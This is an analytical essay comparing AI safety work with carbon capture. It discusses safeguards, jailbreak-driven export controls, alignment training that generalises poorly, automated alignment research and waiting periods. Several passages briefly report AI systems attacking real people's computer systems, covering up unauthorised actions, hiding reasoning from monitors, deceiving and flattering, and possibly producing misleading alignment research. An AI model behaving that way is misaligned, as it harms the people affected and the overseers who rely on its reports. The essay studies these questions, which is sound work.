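Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Suppose a failure is certain without safety measures and would kill 10,000 people. If the measures halve the chance of a failure ever happening, but the failure would then kill 15,000, expected deaths fall to 7,500 and the measures are worth having. If a later failure would kill a million people, however, the measures have to bring the chance below 1% to reduce expected deaths.

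Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get that good. One reason is what they call bottlenecking, the dependence of every safeguard on fallible people and devices. Another is the perfection barrier, which means that near-perfect safety takes ever finer control, while doing damage takes no precision. They argue that even if more powerful AI also provides better protection, as optimists might hope, and protection and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes get ahead, and the later this happens, the worse the result.

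These are good reasons to expect perfect safety to be very hard, but they don't make failure certain. People could also stop making AI more powerful before it fails. A forum reply posted under the paper's title, *AI Safety*, objects that the climber example doesn't fit a pause, the main safety measure many people propose. A pause is more like persuading the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument could support a ban on some kinds of AI research, so this objection narrows the argument but doesn't refute it.

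People who favour **mitigation** accept that AI will fail but try to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. If they succeed, the second premise is wrong, because a later failure need not be worse. Cappelen and colleagues answer that some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone, and that mitigation may itself delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that some measures both delay failure and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber get higher but also let her slow her fall, so climbing with them could be a good idea.

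**Holists** consider more than the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. The first attack then kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total death toll falls from 432,000 to 430,000. So it is a mistake to judge a safety measure only by the size of the first disaster. Other holists argue that AI's benefits could outweigh a catastrophe, or that a more serious first failure would teach people more.

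Cappelen and colleagues reply that the village example works only because the later attacks are certain to happen anyway. With AI, an early accident might lead people to prevent a later one. Preventing small accidents might also make AI seem safe, attract more funding and bring the worst outcome sooner. Both effects are possible, but the paper offers no evidence of how strong they are. They agree that the overall effect is complicated in such cases, which is a considerably weaker claim than the simple conclusion about the chalk.

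### What fixes to the model leave alone

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that alignment makes AI systems safer. Other critics doubt that improving the model alone can make AI safe, because the harm often comes from how people and institutions use it.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, calls safety work necessary but insufficient. According to Deepak P., governments and companies mostly treat AI as safe if nothing visibly goes wrong. For example, an AI system might reject a job applicant for reasons closely linked to race. If the system doesn't disclose those reasons, the applicant may never be able to prove why they were rejected, and the system can still pass as safe. Deepak P. fears that the safety label could give a "veneer" of respectability to harmful uses, such as racist predictive policing and software that keeps gig workers' pay low.

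Deepak P. argues that talk of AI safety has already weakened European regulation. This argument comes closest to claiming that safety work keeps harmful AI in use, but the evidence is thin. It is mainly a comparison of the wording of a 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act with that of a 2023 press release. The Act adopted in 2024 does regulate harmful uses. For example, it bans using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

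*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) bases a similar critique on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system of machines, people and rules. A reliable component doesn't guarantee safety, because people can use accurate facial recognition to persecute a minority. Safety also doesn't always require reliable components. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

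Dobbe criticises developers for taking a finished model as given and adding filters and further training to control what it produces. When problems appear, commercial pressure leads companies to add another layer of software instead of redesigning the system, much as factories add end-of-pipe equipment to treat their pollution. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that simpler models or other solutions may often be better where safety is critical. This proposal is for structural change, but it applies only where a simpler tool can do the job.

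In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe American hospital software that used patients' past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs, although its developers had been concerned about bias. A model that predicted costs more accurately would have had the same flaw. Kroll and colleagues conclude from this and from older disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, that good test results are necessary but don't establish that a model is safe to use.

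In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) applies the argument to the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish, which mostly set limits for a model and check whether it stays within them. Singhal calls this security, since the company itself decides the limits, and reserves "safety" for a level of risk that society accepts. People who confuse the two may feel safer than they are. A gun locked in a safe is secure, for example, but laws, training and social norms are what make a society safe from guns.

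Singhal accepts that safeguards on models are necessary, and says the argument is about definitions and leaves open how well the safeguards work. The strongest objection, Singhal agrees, is that the frameworks already cover deployment risks and assign responsibility within the company. Singhal replies that the company still chooses which risks to include and judges whether its own measures are good enough.

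The structural critics make a good case that safety work on models is incomplete, but that doesn't show that this work keeps harmful systems in use. A hospital might have bought the same algorithm even if nobody had tested it for bias. To support the claim, critics would need to find buyers or regulators who accepted a system because its model had passed safety tests, and who would otherwise have rejected it or chosen something simpler.

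### The fossil fuel community

People writing about AI have compared their field with the fossil fuel industry since at least 2022. In one satirical version, Exxon and Greenpeace belong to the same "fossil fuel community", with Exxon working on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace on fossil fuel safety. They all go to the same parties, and an activist who gets bored of protesting might become a coal baron. The point is that AI safety works much like this, with the companies that build the most powerful systems also employing important safety teams.

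By this comparison, people who fear AI should oppose AI companies, as environmental activists oppose oil companies. Many safety researchers think that nobody yet knows how to control a very powerful AI, and that the best hope is to delay it until somebody does. Helping AI developers seems to work against that goal. People worried about AI also helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind. Opposition can work, as when heavy regulation effectively stopped genetically modified crops in Europe and new nuclear power in the United States.

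The case for cooperating with AI companies is that they pay for useful safety research and give researchers access to their latest models. Researchers on the inside can influence their colleagues and warn the public about reckless behaviour. A hostile campaign might also turn other AI researchers against safety, as oil workers may turn against environmentalists. It would do the most harm to the companies that care most about their reputation for safety, giving an advantage to those that care less.

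That last point depends on how much time opposition would gain. Suppose a fairly careful company would build superintelligent AI in 2040, but if opposition slowed it down, a less careful company would build it in 2044. The four extra years may not be worth the change of developer. If opposition delayed the technology by thirty years, researchers might have time to solve the problem, and the less careful company could use their solution.

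The choice is also less stark than the comparison implies, because companies can support limits on their own industry. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support. Critics of government intervention warned that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

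## How far the comparison between carbon capture and AI safety holds

The comparison between AI companies and oil companies has mostly been a figure of speech. Applying the four steps of the delay argument to AI tests the comparison more strictly, because each step needs its own evidence. There is some direct evidence from AI for steps 1 and 3, but steps 2 and 4 rest mostly on analogy and theory.

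| Step | Direct evidence about AI | Analogy or theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The fix helps the incumbent continue | A developer opened a restricted model to the public after adding safeguards | Wider access did more harm than good |
| 2. This displaces structural change | Almost none | People would otherwise have used less AI, or safer kinds |
| 3. The fix delivers less than people credit it with | Alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations | Decision-makers count on more than it delivers |
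| 4. The lost time cannot be recovered | Very little | Dependence on AI builds up as CO2 does |

### Safeguards and wider access

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only a handful of organisations access to its model Claude Mythos, because it considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version less than three months later. The public version, Fable 5, hands requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

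Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon went out of service because the US government imposed export controls after learning of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. By 1 July both models were back, and Fable 5 had a new automatic filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

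Anthropic kept this arrangement for its November release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) likewise describes one underlying model with different sets of guardrails.

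This is better evidence for step 1 than most carbon capture projects provide. The same model exists with and without the safeguards, and Anthropic gives the safeguards as the reason for wider access. But companies like to credit their safety work, and competition might have led Anthropic to release the model anyway.

The releases don't show that wider access was harmful. Suppose a restricted model has 10,000 users, one of whom wants to cause serious harm, and a public version has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 do. If safeguards stop 99% of those 1,000, ten get through, which is ten times as many as with the restricted model. If safeguards stop 99.95%, the expected number is 0.5, so the public version is safer than the restricted one. The 99% figure from July applied to a single jailbreak, and nobody outside the company knows the overall rate. A full comparison would also count the benefits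 of public access and leave out attackers who would have used another company's model.

Unlike a sulphur scrubber at a power plant, AI safeguards also get in customers' way. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many harmless requests were triggering them. Anthropic continued to block work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology. The cut may have reduced protection only slightly. If 90 of every 100 blocked requests were harmless, Anthropic could stop blocking 85 of those 90 and still catch all ten harmful ones. But a safeguard that allows wider access to a model can be weakened once people are using the model.

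### What people would use instead

A kilowatt-hour from a wind farm can replace one from a coal plant, so critics of carbon capture can name wind power as something it might have displaced. The alternatives to today's AI are less use, narrower systems or slower development, and whether a safeguard helps depends on which of these it is compared with.

Suppose a hospital's general-purpose AI system causes 10 units of harm a year without safeguards and 4 with them. Staff doing the same work cause 5 units, and a narrower tool would cause 2. If the hospital would have bought the system even without safeguards, the safeguards prevent 6 units of harm a year. If it would otherwise have left the work to its staff, the safeguards prevent 1 unit. If it would otherwise have chosen the narrower tool, the safeguards add 2 units. Slower development is even harder to include in this comparison, because the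 alternative is a similar system a few years later.

Some narrower designs exist only as research proposals. One, Scientist AI, would explain observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain it is, but would not pursue goals of its own. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that it needs new architectures and training methods. By contrast, developers can easily add several common alignment methods to their existing training, just as power companies can fit carbon capture to existing power stations. That compatibility could draw money and researchers away from designs like Scientist AI. Nobody has shown that it does, or that Scientist AI would be good enough to replace current systems.

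Dung and Mai also discuss the "safety tax", which is what a developer gives up to make a system safe. They give the example of building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but developers would have to give up so much that many would refuse. Someone who claims that safety work displaced slower AI development therefore has to show that developers might have agreed to slow down.

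The export controls of June 2026 are the closest thing to a test of the comparison. The government restricted two models, which later returned to the market with a better filter. If officials would otherwise have kept them off the market, the filter displaced a real restriction. But the government imposed the controls in response to one jailbreak, and there is no sign that it planned to reduce the country's reliance on AI.

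Anthropic's founders gave safety as a reason for building AI at all, which is a different form of displacement with no close match among power companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

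Their disagreement depends on what the AI industry would look like without Anthropic. Amodei believes that the total risk can be lower with the company than without it. That may be right, but nobody can rerun the past six years to check. OpenAI and DeepMind were already competing, so much of the race would probably have happened anyway.

### What alignment training delivers

Some recent alignment results are impressive. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. After the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The training looked very different from the test, so the model had apparently learned something fairly general. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate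 audits.

Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's efforts to understand how its models work internally, gave a less encouraging overview that December. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since a few methods can work well while most don't. Lindsey's judgement matters more for step 3 because it concerns what developers can usually expect, while the result near zero comes from one test.

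At Petra Nova, the high capture rate applied to only part of the coal unit's gas. An AI model can likewise do very well in the situations its developer tests and badly elsewhere. Engineers can at least measure the rest of the CO2, whereas nobody can list all the situations in which a widely used AI system will operate.

Measuring the shortfall may also be getting harder. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Claude and other systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

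But step 3 compares what a fix delivers with what people expected of it, and some AI researchers have not expected much. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher posting as evhub (2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. The researcher had first made this case to colleagues inside the company. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic, agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. The shortfall is therefore likely to come with stronger models. To establish step 3, a critic would need evidence that customers, executives or governments are planning on more safety than the researchers promise.

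People can expect too much of AI safeguards by assuming that they fail independently. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards all fail in the same circumstances, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. Someone who wrongly assumes independence counts the same protection ten times, much as several companies can count on the same tonne of carbon removal.

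Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't give a probability of failure for real systems, but it is a good reason not to add up safety measures the way one adds up tonnes of carbon.

### Lost skills and dependence

Step 4 is unusually strong for the climate because warming depends on cumulative CO2 emissions. AI has no equivalent total. A company can withdraw a model, as the interruption of June 2026 showed, and the model's effects may then fade. However, that interruption came only weeks after the launch, before many organisations could have come to depend on the models.

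Losing skills would make AI harder to withdraw. Suppose a hospital stops training people to read scans because software does it, and 5% of its remaining skilled readers retire each year. After 14 years, about half are left. If training a new reader takes ten years, the hospital could recover from losing the software only slowly and at great expense, and only if somebody still knows how to teach the skill.

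AI development may be an early case of such dependence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025, because they delegate much of the work to AI. The amount of code is a crude measure of output, but a company with that much new code to maintain would struggle to go back to writing and checking everything by hand.

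Kulveit and colleagues describe a deeper kind of dependence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, even if no AI system ever rebels. For example, a government that gets most of its money from a few AI companies has less to fear from a general strike. People might then lose the political power to reverse the change, which makes this kind of dependence a stronger candidate for step 4 than lost skills.

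Alignment has limits. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still replace the owner's workers, so better alignment might speed up their replacement. But this argument is theoretical, and governments could tax AI companies, share their profits or protect voting rights long before people lost their influence.

There is little empirical research on dependence. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) say that AI can cause lasting environmental harm through path dependence and by being built into infrastructure, among other ways, and they warn of the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge. They reviewed the literature and interviewed six experts, but they say the interviews don't establish how common these effects are.

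Delay also has opposite meanings in the two cases. Critics of carbon capture fear that fossil fuels will be replaced too late, whereas many critics of AI fear that stronger systems will come too soon. A fix that slows AI development therefore gains time for safety research and laws, even if it leaves the industry in place.

### Leaving alignment to future AI

The closest match to promised carbon removal is the plan to have future AI systems solve alignment. In both cases, people take a risk now because they expect a better technology to deal with it later.

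OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run many copies. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

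Similarly, governments announced carbon capture projects and then didn't pay for enough of them. But the end of one team doesn't show that the idea was bad, or that OpenAI would have developed AI more slowly without the pledge. Others have continued the work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, still gives automated alignment research a central role in solving the problem.

The idea has since produced some results, an advantage over large-scale carbon removal, which has delivered very little. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

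AI has done worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it.

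The results differ because Chen and colleagues' agents could measure whether a failure became less common, so they could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. Nobody can reliably measure whether a much stronger future model is safe, so researchers have to judge which evidence to trust. Small open models are also much easier to study than the systems the plan is ultimately meant for.

An AI system able to align superintelligence may have to be stronger than today's models, so a developer who believes in relying on one has a reason to build the more dangerous system first. Carbon removal mostly lacks this problem, because nobody needs to burn more coal to build a direct air capture plant. The AI system might also be misaligned itself and produce alignment research that looks right but isn't, whereas a broken air capture machine only fails to remove CO2.

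In Grant and colleagues' climate model, even a modest risk that carbon removal would fail justified deep early emissions cuts under a strict temperature target. By the same logic, a developer that puts avoiding a catastrophe above nearly everything else should plan for the possibility that automated alignment fails, even if failure is unlikely. Only the reasoning carries over, because nobody knows the probabilities for AI. There is also no evidence yet of how much the promise of automated alignment has sped up AI development, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate their research whether or not it helps with alignment.

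### Safety work that slows a release

Much AI safety work consists of testing, which sometimes reveals that a system is more dangerous than its developer thought. Carbon capture equipment doesn't do this for a coal plant. In this respect, AI safety work is closer to the research that linked smoking to cancer than to the cigarette filter. The argument that fixes delay structural change applies best to work that makes an AI system more acceptable, such as filters and alignment training. It applies less well to testing because, although good results reassure people, bad ones can stop a release.

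Safety concerns recently slowed the development of Anthropic's next model. The company delayed the start of main training by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei, the CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Safety also temporarily took priority over sales when Mythos was restricted in the spring.

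These examples count against the claim that safety work only extends the use of AI. But they are small and voluntary, and the company that decides when to end a delay also benefits from moving fast.

If alignment became fully reliable, people would have one less reason to reduce their reliance on AI. That would not be a fault in alignment, just as a capture unit that eliminated all of a kiln's emissions would do no climate harm by keeping the kiln open. Other reasons would remain, including misuse by the people who control AI systems and the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An honest case for alignment therefore has to state which harms alignment removes.

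### Making stronger models depend on tests

In November, Amodei published a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September call for slower development. The sequel outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Governments could block risky training under this plan, but Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

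A law requiring AI developers to pass outside tests before building or releasing a stronger model would stop them from using expected progress in alignment to excuse present risks. Separate climate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal work similarly, because they stop a government from using expected removal to excuse missing emission cuts. Britain's 2009 rule that new coal plants had to capture part of their CO2 from the start is an even closer match to such a law.

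A government can limit emissions to 12 million tonnes, for example, and count them, but AI alignment has no agreed unit, so regulators would have to decide which behaviours to test and how much failure to accept. If a model's reasoning becomes harder to read, they may also miss a problem and pass the model. Tests would therefore need regular revision by people who don't work for the developer.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. That is a good reason to have a public body run the tests, but not to reject them. Amodei's own plan relies partly on governments and outside evaluators.

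The waiting period in the plan is weaker than a test because it ends whether or not anyone has made the model safer. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new leading model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company's training delay is closer to a test, since it will continue past January if Anthropic itself judges that progress on safety and security isn't good enough.

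In one model of AI progress, a 60-day wait for each new AI model would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In the September essay, Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining even one year would take a wait of nearly six months for each new AI model. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from a single model of a process that hasn't happened yet, but the reason for the small effect is convincing.

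In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop and not just slow down a little. Häggström supposes that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once AI improves itself. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days at most. Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step, which is fair if longer waits follow. On its own, the wait is much closer to a promise of later restraint than to a binding limit. A developer could wait the full 14 days and still release a model that had failed every safety test.
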